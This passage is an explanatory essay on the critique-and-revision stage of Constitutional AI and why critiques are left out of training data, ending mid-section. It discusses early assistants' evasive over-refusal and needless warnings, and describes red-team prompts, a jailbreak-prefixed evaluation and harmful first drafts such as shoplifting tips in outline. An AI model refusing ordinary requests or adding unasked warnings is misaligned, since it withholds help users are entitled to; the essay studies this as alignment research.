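# Critique and revision in Constitutional AI, and why the critiques are left out of the training data

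## What Constitutional AI is and where critique and revision fit

Constitutional AI is a method for training a language-model assistant to avoid harmful answers. It replaces human judgements about harm with a short written list of principles, called the constitution. The AI company Anthropic published the method on 15 December 2022. In the first stage, a model answers a red-team prompt (a prompt written to draw out something harmful), critiques its own answer under one of the principles, and rewrites the answer to address the critique. Anthropic's researchers then trained a model on the prompt and the rewritten answer. They left out the first draft and the critique, even though only the critique explains what was wrong with the draft. Whether leaving out the critiques wastes anything depends on what they contribute to the rewrites and on what a model would gain from learning to write critiques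 itself.

### From a pretrained model to an assistant

An assistant starts as a pretrained model, a large neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given a question, a pretrained model may answer it or continue with more questions, since many web pages consist of questions. Developers turn the model into an assistant by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples they choose. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with an answer, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer to that prompt. The model learns to produce whatever text is used as the answer, so if developers use critiques as answers, it learns to write critiques.

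People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good answer themselves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Constitutional AI grew out of Anthropic's own version of RLHF, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. For helpfulness, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, they tried to bait the model into harmful behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The first batch of data held about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

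The researchers used these comparisons to train a preference model, a network that gives any reply a single score. Only differences between scores carry meaning. If reply A scores s_A and reply B scores s_B, the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Equal scores therefore mean that either reply is equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply about a 73 percent chance. In the last step, the assistant writes replies to many prompts, the preference model scores each reply, and reinforcement learning shifts the assistant towards replies that score well. Bai, Jones and colleagues also subtracted a small penalty from the reward as the assistant drifted from its starting point, though they suspected it was unnecessary. Human judgement affects the assistant only through the score, and the data records only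 which reply a crowdworker preferred, not the reasons for the choice.

The two kinds of comparison were in separate datasets, so the researchers could train on one or both. A helpful-only model learns from the helpfulness comparisons alone. It follows instructions well, including ones it should refuse, and the April paper found such models far easier to red-team than models trained on both datasets. The two goals conflicted so strongly that a preference model that had learned mainly one of them did much worse than chance at judging the other. In Constitutional AI, the helpful-only model writes the first drafts, the critiques and the revisions. Its drafts contain plenty of harmful content to correct, and it will criticise and rewrite them when asked.

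### What was wrong with human labels for harm

The April 2022 assistants tended to be evasive. Early in that project, many of them gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai, Jones and colleagues thought this happened because training had pushed too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. Being helpful is much harder to learn than refusing. To refuse, a model only needs to recognise that a request is harmful, and a line like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to earn a very good score on a red-team prompt.

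The data collection method added to the problem, because crowdworkers on the harmlessness task chose the worse reply and the conversation continued from there. Models therefore learned what to avoid but saw almost no skilled responses to harmful requests. The researchers had hoped for a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it, which they informally called a "hostage negotiator".

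Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Constitutional AI* that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs, and that an assistant could keep evading for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question. They wanted an assistant that still declines to help with unethical requests but always engages and explains why. Giving users reasons was therefore part of the goal from the beginning, which makes the decision to drop the critiques less odd.

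Their other complaint was that the labels are a poor record of what a developer wants. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of them. Companies often keep them private, and publishing them would not help much, since nobody can read and summarize that many. The labels are also noisy. In the April work, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time. And a developer who changes the objective has to pay for new labels. A constitution is easier to inspect and change. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for the critique-and-revision stage, which anyone can read in a few minutes and a developer can edit before running the process again. They admitted that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes, and thought a wider group of stakeholders should redo the work.

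Constitutional AI also had a longer-term motive. If AI systems come to match or exceed people at more tasks, people will need help supervising them, and some of that help may have to come from other AI systems. Those systems can only help if they can tell harmful answers from harmless ones. To test this ability, the researchers gave models of various sizes 438 pairs of replies and asked which reply in each pair was better. The largest models, particularly when they reasoned step by step before choosing, were nearly as accurate as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

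The claim to have used no human labels for harm is accurate, but the method still relied on other human work. Training for helpfulness used 135,296 human comparisons, and people wrote 42,496 of the red-team prompts, the principles, and the worked examples that showed the model what a critique looks like. Bai and colleagues also warned that needing fewer people might lead developers to deploy systems that no human has thoroughly tested or observed.

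### The two stages

In the supervised stage, the helpful-only model answers a red-team prompt, then criticises and revises its answer four times, each time under a principle drawn at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions. Because they did not start from the helpful-only model, they added ordinary helpful answers to the training data to keep the new model useful. They called the result SL-CAI, where SL stands for supervised learning. This stage mainly prepares the model for reinforcement learning, which can only reward answers that the model actually produces. There is little to reward if the model seldom refuses thoughtfully, and fine-tuning on revisions makes such refusals common before reinforcement learning begins. Crowdworkers judged SL-CAI less harmful than the helpful-only model but still more harmful than a model trained by human feedback to be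 both helpful and harmless.

The reinforcement-learning stage follows the RLHF recipe, except that AI comparisons replace human ones for harmlessness. SL-CAI generates two answers to each red-team prompt, and another model, the feedback model, picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers mixed these comparisons with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used its scores as the reward for further training of SL-CAI. They described the resulting model, RL-CAI, as "virtually never evasive". Critique and revision are used only to produce the supervised data, so they influence RL-CAI only through the model it starts from.

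### Earlier and later work

Bai and colleagues called three earlier methods very similar to their supervised stage. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos et al., 2022), people wrote feedback on summaries and a model used it to refine them. The researchers then fine-tuned a model to produce the best refinement from the original input alone, so the feedback was left out of the fine-tuning data there too. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) trained models to write critiques, mainly for people to read, and labellers who had these critiques found about 50 percent more flaws in summaries. *Ethical-Advice Taker* (Zhao, Khashabi et al., 2021) added ethical principles to a question-answering model's input and found that the large models of the day did not respond to them properly.

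Anthropic no longer follows the 2022 method as published. In January 2026, it replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons for the values it wants its Claude models to hold, and said that its approach had "evolved significantly" since it first trained Claude with Constitutional AI in 2023. Claude still writes training answers in line with that document and ranks candidate answers. Other researchers stay closer to the original. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a pipeline with separate templates for the draft, the critique and the revision, in which the critique includes a list of required changes. The supervised fine-tuning of a Mistral model then used only the initial prompt and the revised answer.

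### Three kinds of text that go by the name of reasoning

In discussions of this subject, "reasoning" can mean the critique, the explanation inside an answer, or the text that some models write before they answer. An argument for keeping one of these isn't necessarily an argument for keeping another. Bai and colleagues introduce their method with an example that helps distinguish them. A user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful-only model's first draft recommends an app that can do it.

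The model's critique of that draft is that the reply is harmful because hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The model then uses the critique to rewrite the draft. The researchers hoped critiques would provide "more transparency into the model's reasoning process". People who inspect the data can read the critiques, but SL-CAI is never trained on them.

The revision tells the user that hacking into a neighbour's wifi is an invasion of privacy, advises strongly against it, and warns of legal trouble. It gives almost exactly the same reasons as the critique. These reasons are part of the answer, so they stay in the training data. In this case, then, removing the critique does not produce a model that refuses without saying why. If the revision had only refused, removing the critique would have that effect. Whether the revision gives reasons depends on how the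 revision request and the principles are worded.

In Anthropic's more recent work, "reasoning" often means this user-facing explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training on answers in which the assistant shows good reasons for behaving well worked better than training on the good behaviour alone. It specifies that this means the explanation the user sees, not the model's internal reasoning trace, which was switched off in the training data. The result therefore bears on what a revised answer should contain, but leaves open whether Constitutional AI should also include the critique in the training data.

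A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is text in which a model works through a problem before it gives its final answer. The wifi example has none, and SL-CAI learns to go straight from the question to the answer. A trace may well include something like a critique, if the model drafts a reply, finds fault with it and starts again. But the 2022 critiques were written to produce the training data and then left out of it, whereas a model that uses traces writes a new one each time it answers a user, and developers have to train it deliberately to do so. In some runs of the reinforcement-learning stage, Bai and colleagues had the feedback model write a chain of thought before choosing between two answers. These chains of thought affected which answer counted as better, but the assistant did not learn to write them. A developer can discard every critique and still train a model to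 write long traces, or can train it to write a trace and then give the user a one-line refusal.

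## Running the loop on a harmful prompt

A language model continues the text it is given, called its context. Bai and colleagues got a first draft, a critique and a revision from the same helpful-only model by changing its context.

### One round on the wifi prompt

The context starts with only the user's question about hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model writes a first draft. The researchers then add a critique request, an instruction written in advance to point out anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" in the last reply. The model continues the text with a critique. The researchers then add a revision request, also written in advance, to rewrite the reply without any such content, and the model continues with the revision.

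| What the model writes | What its context holds | Result in the wifi example |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | The user's question | Recommends an app for the job |
| Critique | Worked examples, the question, the draft, the critique request | Hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal |
| Revision | All of the above, plus the critique and the revision request | Advises against it, for the same two reasons |
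| Next critique | Worked examples, the question, the revision, a new critique request | Depends on the next principle |

Neither request mentions wifi or privacy. The same two instructions would work for a question about poison or tax fraud, and the model applies their general wording to a particular answer when it writes the critique. A model writes from left to right, so the revision can draw on the critique only if the critique comes first. A critique written afterwards could only rationalise the existing revision. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the critique first for this reason in *Reflect*, which runs a similar loop while a model is answering users.

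At the end of the round, the researchers join the revision directly to the question, cutting out everything in between, including the first draft and its critique. The result has the same format as the original question and draft, so it can go through the loop again.

### Worked examples, and why the model needed them

When the model is asked for a revision, its context holds a question, an answer, a critique and two different instructions. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues addressed this with few-shot prompting, which means putting a few finished examples of a task in the context before the real case. The examples all had the same layout, and a model tends to continue a pattern that is repeated in its context.

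There were five examples. In four of them, the user asks about burning down a house for the insurance, whether consent is always necessary for sex, setting fire to a boss's car, and why poor people are so "self-entitled". In the fifth, added for variety, the model checks its own explanation of Mercury's orbit for accuracy and corrects claims it made too confidently. In the examples about the boss and about poor people, the critique says the assistant's answer is already good, and the revision repeats it word for word. These two examples show the model that it may leave a good answer unchanged, which it would be unlikely to learn if every example needed fixing. The examples are not polished. One critique says that arson "should be condoned", presumably a slip for the opposite.

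Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) describes a replication with a small open model from Mistral. The model's revisions could begin with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", and a model fine-tuned on them would learn to start its answers the same way. To prevent this, the team wrote its own worked examples instead of using Anthropic's, which it thought came from too different a model.

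### Principles, rounds and temperature

Each of the 16 principles is a pair of requests like the two in the wifi example. Many are worded differently but mean nearly the same thing. Others are narrower, covering misogyny, help with crime, whether a sensitive friend or therapist might have given the answer, and whether it suits young children. Each round draws one principle at random from the full list, regardless of the prompt's topic or which principles earlier rounds used. Bai and colleagues wanted principles that stress different aspects of harm so that the revisions would be more diverse.

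With one draw in each of the four rounds, the chance that a given principle comes up at least once is

1 − (15/16)^4 ≈ 0.23

The principle about young children comes up for nearly a quarter of prompts. For about a third of prompts, at least one principle comes up more than once.

Some of the critique requests ask whether anything is wrong with the answer, while others are worded as if something is. Four of the 16 ask for the strongest argument that the answer is harmful or could be better. A model trained to follow instructions will usually come up with one, even when the answer is fine.

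The last setting is the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. The model gives every candidate token i a number z_i, and the temperature T determines how those numbers become probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

At temperature T = 1, the model picks tokens in proportion to its own unadjusted probabilities. As T approaches 0, it almost always picks the most likely token. Bai and colleagues used T = 1 throughout, but did not explain that choice or why they stopped at four rounds. They probably wanted variety, since at a temperature near 0 the same prompt and principle would produce much the same text every time. But sampling at T = 1 also means that some critiques and revisions are worse than the model's best attempt.

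### Four rounds on a question about theft

Bai and colleagues show all four rounds for one example, in which the user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The 52-billion-parameter helpful-only model suggests going when the store is busy, taking small things like candy and batteries, and avoiding items with security tags.

In its first critique, the model writes that its response gives practical advice on committing a crime. It also makes a stranger objection, that stealing cheap items can harm lower-income communities and store employees. In the first revision, it removes all of the original advice, writes that stealing is unethical and illegal, and suggests food banks or assistance programmes if the user has trouble affording groceries.

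In the second critique, the model calls this answer "perfect", and the second revision changes only a few words. In the third critique, the model complains that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already does, and asks for stronger language. The third revision adds that theft harms both other people and the thief, and ends with a request that the user not commit a crime.

The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children. Nothing in the prompt suggests that a child is asking, so the randomly drawn principle was presumably the one about children. The fourth revision leaves out the law and says that stealing is wrong and can hurt people.

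The third round stressed the legal point, and the fourth removed it. This can happen because each round applies a single principle to the current answer, with no record of what earlier rounds were meant to fix. The final answer is as harmless as the first revision but gives an adult less information. The reasons a user reads therefore depend partly on which principle happened to come up last.

### What the scores show

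Bai and colleagues measured the effect of repeated revision by scoring first drafts and successive revisions with three preference models. One was trained on human comparisons of harmlessness, one on human comparisons of helpfulness, and one on both. The harmlessness and combined scores rose with every revision. The helpfulness score fell, as expected on red-team prompts, where the most helpful reply in the narrow sense often explains how to do something harmful, such as steal.

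The steady rise suggests that more rounds help, but the researchers advised taking it "with a grain of salt", because preference-model scores become less well calibrated as they get higher. Near the top of the scale, a one-point lead may reflect a smaller real preference than it should, or none.

An experiment in the April 2022 paper shows how high scores can mislead. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained an assistant against one of them. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model supplying the reward gave the assistant higher scores than the other did. The experiment is only loosely comparable, because nobody trained the revisions against a score. Still, the large change from first draft to first revision is easier to trust than a small gain from the third revision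 to the fourth.

The harmlessness score may also reward evasiveness. Bai and colleagues suspected that their preference models had learned from crowdworkers to favour evasive replies, so a revision might score higher just by saying less. When the researchers read the revisions, they found few evasive ones, which is some reassurance.

They also varied the number of principles and found no significant effect on harmlessness scores. Since many of the principles overlap, a few general ones may remove most of the harm that the full list would. The researchers still expected a longer list to produce more diverse answers, which would help exploration during reinforcement learning. They present this as a finding in the caption to their graph, but write in the main text that they had not studied it quantitatively. The case for using 16 principles rather than fewer therefore rests on a plausible guess.

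### How many rounds to run

Bai and colleagues read the samples and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while later improvements were harder to see. In *Reflect*, Bell and colleagues also found that one round was often enough for a meaningful improvement with constitutions of five to 12 principles.

They measured the effect of continued revision using GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model, and an adapted version of Self-Refine, an earlier method of repeated self-correction. With 12 deliberately awkward principles, answers written with the principles in view broke them 7.7 percent of the time. One cycle of Self-Refine reduced that to 1.8 percent. Letting it run further reduced the rate to 1.4 percent but used nearly three times as many tokens. With an easier constitution that the model already followed, the unrevised answers broke principles 0.27 percent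 of the time, and the rate was about twice as high after revision. The difference could be noise at such low rates, but there was certainly no improvement to justify the extra text.

Studies of other tasks disagree about how many rounds of revision help. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five passes on a question-answering dataset and found that a model revising its own work gained almost nothing after the first pass. It recommends using the computation for independent samples or outside checks instead. In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025), quality levelled off only after about three rounds. The task may explain the difference. An answer can satisfy some of a user's detailed instructions and miss others, leaving more to fix in later rounds, whereas a single rewrite can remove all the advice on theft.

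A developer can also let the model decide when to stop. In *Reflect*, the model first rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, and revises only if a rating is below 3. This saves tokens and protects good answers from needless changes. A follow-up, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), replaces the ratings with a few sentences of reasoning and a one-word decision, KEEP or REVISE. *PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives the decision to a second model, which checks replies in mental-health conversations against a clinical rubric and either allows them or sends them back with feedback. A similar check would probably have ended the grocery example after the first revision.

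In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) asked for a critique that recommended refusing "if necessary". They found that those two words helped stop their models from flagging and rewriting harmless answers.

Extra rounds also produce more training data. Anthropic fine-tuned on the revisions from every round, so four rounds gave it four answers to each prompt. The later answers are more useful the more they differ from the first, and in the grocery example the second hardly differs at all.

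### Which principles to apply

A random draw can pick a principle that has nothing to do with the problem. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a course project posted on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which a Mistral model explains how to steal an iPhone from an Apple store and the draw picks the misogyny principle. In its critique, the model writes that creating a "distraction" might imply using a woman to do it, but calls this far-fetched. The revision is free of gender bias but still explains how to steal the phone. A later round would probably catch this, but the bad revision would already be in the training data.

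The project tried to match principles to answers. The model chose up to three labels for its draft from a list of 13, such as "illegal" or "racist", and each principle p received odds of

odds(p) = |C_p| × log(13 / |M_p|) × max over a in C_p of log(16 / n_a)

Here M_p is the set of labels that fit the principle, C_p is the set of those labels that the model also chose for the draft, and n_a is the number of principles that label a fits. The two logarithms keep broad principles and common labels from outweighing narrow principles and rare labels. A principle that shares no label with the draft gets odds of zero, which should rule out the misogyny principle for the iPhone answer.

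The model chose no label for about 60 percent of the 3,000 drafts, and the project discarded those drafts. After further training on preferences, the resulting model avoided harm on only four of ten prompts when a well-known jailbreak text came first. A model trained with random draws avoided harm on all ten, as did a mixed version that used a random draw when there were no labels. The mixed version also scored slightly higher on a helpfulness test. The evidence is thin, since one person judged the answers to only ten prompts, but it suggests that the discarded drafts were worth keeping.

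In a larger comparison, Delage, Canu and colleagues (*Statutory AI*, 2026) replaced the constitution with articles of the French Penal Code and had a model sort 1,000 adversarial prompts into five themes, such as fraud and discrimination. They compared a single round using the articles for the matching theme with four rounds using randomly drawn principles. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful and the average time per prompt.

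| Model | First drafts | After four random rounds | After one matched round | Time: four rounds / one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% | 101 s / 44 s |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% | 71 s / 32 s |
| Qwen 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% | 151 s / 48 s |

The matched round was better and took less than half the time, but matching may not be the only reason. The revision request in that round was also much stricter, banning harmful content even in fiction and asking for an empathetic tone. All the prompts fell within the five themes, so the test did not cover harms with no matching article. Delage and colleagues note that broad principles cover more kinds of harm.

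Another solution is to apply many principles at once. *Reflect* puts the whole constitution in the context, and the follow-up draws eight to 15 principles for each prompt from a pool of 125. An irrelevant principle then can't take up a whole round, and the model has to weigh competing principles together instead of revising to satisfy one and then undoing that revision to satisfy the next. But every answer then needs a longer context.

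### Which model writes

The model that writes the drafts has to produce harmful answers, or there will be nothing to revise. Hugging Face chose its Mistral model because it followed instructions well and had few guardrails. Harmful drafts are harder to get from recent models with safety training. When Delage and colleagues tried older sets of red-team prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, they could not get a harmful answer, so they switched to prompts that disguise the request.

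The model must also recognise harm when asked for a critique, and small models vary widely in this. Chacón Menke and Phan tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters after removing their tendency to refuse. On 90 harmful prompts, the two based on Meta's Llama improved most. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to notice that an answer was harmful, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful content. Llama 3.1 tended to recognise the harm but add a warning instead of removing the dangerous material.

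Removing the refusals seems to have damaged the Qwen model's ability to apply what it had learned about harm. The stripped model could still pick out harmful situations in a multiple-choice test, but when asked directly whether something was wrong, it nearly always answered no. A developer who needs an uncensored model should therefore check its critiques on a sample of prompts before generating data in bulk.

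One model can write the drafts while another critiques and revises them. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell and colleagues had the model in training write the drafts, while the larger GPT-4.1 decided whether to revise them and wrote the critiques and revisions. This lets a more capable model correct the mistakes that the smaller model actually makes. But a model fine-tuned on those revisions is partly imitating GPT-4.1, including what it tends to refuse and how it explains its refusals.

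## Whether the critique improves the revision

A developer could save a step in every round by skipping the critique and asking for a revision right after the model's first draft. How much would be lost depends on how far the model uses its critiques when it revises. The new model is trained on the revisions without the critiques, so it can learn from a critique only through the changes that critique made to the revision.

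### Revising with and without a critique

Bai and colleagues compared revisions written in the usual way, after a critique, with revisions written directly from the revision request. Models of several sizes each wrote both kinds, and one 52-billion-parameter preference model, trained on comparisons of harmlessness, scored them all.

Small models generally got better harmlessness scores when they wrote a critique before revising. Large models scored about the same with or without one. The graph's caption describes revisions with critiques as "always slightly better", while the main text reports no noticeable difference for large models. Both can be true if the gap was small but steady. The paper's list of contributions says critiques improve harmlessness and doesn't mention model size, which makes the claim too strong for the largest models.

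A model that skips the critique still gets much guidance from the revision request, which names what to remove. The request for the principle about crime lists violence, theft, hacking and robbery, so a model that has just recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi hardly needs a critique to identify the hacking. Comparing revisions with and without critiques therefore measures only what the model gains by writing out how the principle applies to its answer before rewriting it. Small models probably need to write out that step, which large models can do while they rewrite.

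A few principles lose more of their content than others when the critique step is removed. One critique request is about whether the user is deliberately baiting the assistant, but the paired revision request is only for an answer that says nothing harmful. Bai and colleagues did not break their results down by principle, so the average would hide any benefit limited to cases like this.

Preference models are also less reliable near the top of their scale, where a large model's revisions are likely to fall. The one used here scored only harmlessness, so two revisions could score the same even if one explained the problem to the user much better. The researchers used critiqued revisions for everything that followed, and never trained a second SL-CAI model on direct revisions to see whether the finished model would differ.

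### Critiques that were wrong

When Bai and colleagues read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model, they found that some critiques were reasonable but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first drafts.

A flawed critique can still help because nearly all the drafts were answers to red-team prompts, and almost any complaint about harm helps improve such an answer. In the grocery example, the odd objection in the first critique didn't hurt the revision because the main objection was right. Overstated critiques do more damage when the draft is already good, since the model may then add unnecessary warnings.

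The same example gives a hint that the critiques do affect the revisions. None of the 16 revision requests asks for stronger discouragement, so the third revision's closing plea not to commit a crime most likely came from the critique. The fourth round is harder to interpret because the critique and the revision request both asked for an answer better suited to children.

Bai and colleagues kept the critique step because they thought it might make the model's reasoning more transparent and might help models uncover subtler harms or unintended consequences. Their results weaken the first reason. If a large model revises about as well without a critique, and its critiques are often wrong, then a critique is an unreliable record of why the answer changed. The second reason is plausible but untested. Written analysis should help most with harms that are easy to miss, and an average over prompts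 designed to provoke blatant harms would barely show this benefit.

The critiques' inaccuracy is also a reason to leave them out of the training data, since a model fine-tuned on them would have learned to make the same mistaken and exaggerated criticisms.

### Human feedback on summaries

If model-written critiques improve revisions only slightly, it's unclear whether critiques in general don't help or these ones were poor. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* by paying people to write the feedback. A 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, tuned to follow instructions, summarised Reddit posts. Annotators described the most important shortcoming of each summary, and the model then rewrote the summary. Other people judged whether the rewrite was better than the original and whether it dealt with the annotator's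 main point.

| How the model rewrote the summary | Preferred to the initial summary | Dealt with the main point |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 59.4% ± 2.1 | 30.8% ± 2.1 |
| With feedback | 63.9% ± 2.0 | 49.6% ± 2.2 |
| With feedback, best of five rewrites | 69.1% ± 1.9 | 57.4% ± 2.2 |

If 50 percent counts as no improvement, the model gained about two-thirds as much when it was simply told to improve its summary as when it was given feedback. The researchers called this surprising. The 4.5-point gap between the two results is only about one and a half times its standard error (treating the two figures as independent), so it could be partly or wholly due to chance.

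The last column gives much clearer evidence that the model used the feedback. The share of rewrites that dealt with the main point rose by almost 19 percentage points, about six standard errors. But the model still missed that point half the time with the feedback, and fixed it nearly a third of the time without the feedback. Summaries that people wrote from scratch dealt with the point 74 percent of the time. That figure slightly overstates how well the human writers did, because the same annotator wrote both the feedback and the ideal summary for each post.

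In the best-of-five condition, the model wrote five rewrites and picked the one it judged to have best incorporated the feedback, so it used the feedback twice. Scheurer and colleagues had no condition with five rewrites and no feedback, so some of the extra gain may come from having more rewrites to choose from. Constitutional AI has no such selection step, so the 63.9 percent figure is the closer comparison. But that figure also came from human feedback, which was probably more accurate than the critiques Bai and colleagues read.

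### Giving the model the wrong critique

These results could mean that the critique helps by telling the model what to change, or that the instruction to rewrite produces most of the improvement and the critique adds little. Removing the critique cannot fully separate these explanations, because it removes both the specific advice and the general signal that something is wrong.

Swapping critiques between answers is a better test of whether their content matters. If it does, a critique of a different answer should help much less than a critique of the answer being revised, and may make the revision worse. The swap should make little difference if most of the improvement comes from the instruction to revise. Neither Bai et al. nor Scheurer et al. tried this.

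Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested how feedback affects revision on a benchmark of writing tasks in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, revised the same first drafts in every condition, and only the feedback changed. They also trained a second copy of the model as a critic, rewarding it for critiques that identified a real weakness, that the reviser followed, and that led to an improvement on that point. The first drafts scored 72.33 on average.

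| Feedback given to the reviser | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| A critique from a 120-billion-parameter model with no critic training | +1.49 |
| The trained critic's critique of this draft | +2.78 |

Each reading is partly right. The content of a critique clearly matters, since critiques of the right draft produced five times the gain of critiques written for another draft. The mismatched critiques also did worse than no critique, so they had some influence on the revisions. Adding general advice to the bare instruction to improve made almost no difference.

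However, the instruction alone achieved about a third of the gain from using the trained critic, and about two-thirds of the gain from using the larger, untrained one. The second proportion is close to what Scheurer and colleagues found, and is more relevant to Constitutional AI because nobody had trained the helpful-only model specifically to write useful critiques.

The results are more lopsided in mathematics, where most of a small model's gain came from revising without critiques. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) had models attempt each problem eight times, rework every attempt over four rounds, and vote on the final answer. On a set of 500 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4 percent by voting on its first attempts, 55.6 percent after reworking them without critiques, and 58.0 percent with critiques. A seven-billion-parameter model specialised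 in mathematics went from 79.0 to 80.4 and then 81.6 percent. The smaller model gained more from critiques on four of the five problem sets, which resembles the pattern in Anthropic's graph. However, the two models differ in training as well as size, and on the smallest sets the differences amount to one or two questions.

Critique content can also matter during training. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to produce a corrected solution from a problem, a flawed attempt and a critique, then tested it on problems without attempts or critiques. On one set of competition problems, the model scored 31.7 percent after training with relevant critiques, 26.7 percent with the same generic sentence in place of every critique, and 18.3 percent with critiques of unrelated problems. Unlike in Constitutional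 AI, the model read critiques during this training, though it did not learn to write them.

### Whether the model does what the critique asks

A correct critique doesn't improve the revision if the model can't carry it out. Scheurer and colleagues tested this with a simple task in which the feedback named up to three offensive words to delete from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 percent of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter version only 8.2 percent.

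That seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that small models benefited most from critiques. The difference between the tasks may explain this. Deleting three particular words and nothing else requires precise editing, whereas a small model can make a harmful answer much safer just by recognizing the harm and declining. Bai and colleagues' small models may have gained more from the critique's general signal that an answer was harmful than from its details. A large model can follow the details better but needs them less when the harm is obvious.

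Kim and colleagues found a similar split when they varied the critic and the reviser separately. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge model rated more highly, but revisers did not follow them more closely, and two of the five revisers followed them less. Larger revisers given the same critiques followed them more closely, by 1.0 to 1.8 points on a ten-point scale, and improved their answers more. Some of that improvement may come from the larger revisers' better writing rather than from the critiques. In one example, a 32-billion-parameter critic proposed coordinated changes to a martial-arts story's symbolism, rivalry, climax and dialogue. The eight-billion-parameter reviser used only a few of the symbols, although it had carried out most of a smaller critic's more modest suggestions.

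The best recent models have largely overcome this difficulty, at least where the feedback is exact. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models writing constraints that a program could check, such as an exact word count or required words in certain positions. After each attempt, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4 percent for the smallest Qwen3 model to 99.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

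Size did not predict success well among the open models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8 percent and Qwen3 32B averaged 56.0 percent. When Llama and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts written by one of them, Llama's success rate was at least 59 percentage points higher, so differences in the quality of the first drafts do not fully explain the results. Some models barely changed the length of a text when told exactly how many words to cut, and failed attempts often repeated an earlier version word for word.

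Judging harm is harder to check than counting words, and the critique itself may be mistaken. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) measured how often GPT-4 preferred a revised answer to the original across dialogue, summaries, questions, mathematics and code. Models that revised without a critique scored 72.6. With critiques from five different critic models, the scores ranged from 63.6 to 75.8, so some critics led to worse revisions than having no critique. After Yu and colleagues trained the same five critics on whether their critiques led to better revisions, the scores rose to between 78.8 and 84.3.

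They also trained critics to write critiques that a judge model preferred. Human evaluators liked these critiques more than those of two untrained models, but the resulting revisions were about equally good. Finding a sample of critiques sensible is therefore weak evidence that they improve the answers.

*CriticGEC* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast in correcting Chinese grammar. Critiques from an untuned Qwen3-8B model made the corrections worse. When the reviser was told only that its answer was wrong, it found slightly more errors but also made many more unnecessary changes. Detailed critiques from a trained critic raised the main accuracy score from 19.0 to 46.4.

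A model that follows critiques closely will follow bad ones too, so the inaccurate critiques that Bai and colleagues could tolerate in 2022 may do more damage with a current model. Before generating critiques for a whole dataset, a developer can run a few hundred red-team prompts with no critique, the right critique, and a critique swapped in from another example, then score the revisions for harm and for how well they explain a refusal. If revisions made without a critique score as well as those made with the right one, the critique step adds compute without improving the training answers.

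## Building the training example: what is kept and what is dropped

After four rounds, the loop has produced a first draft, four critiques and four revisions for a single prompt. Bai and colleagues left most of this text out of the training data. They built each training example from the prompt and a revision, arranged as an ordinary exchange between a user and an assistant.

### One finished record

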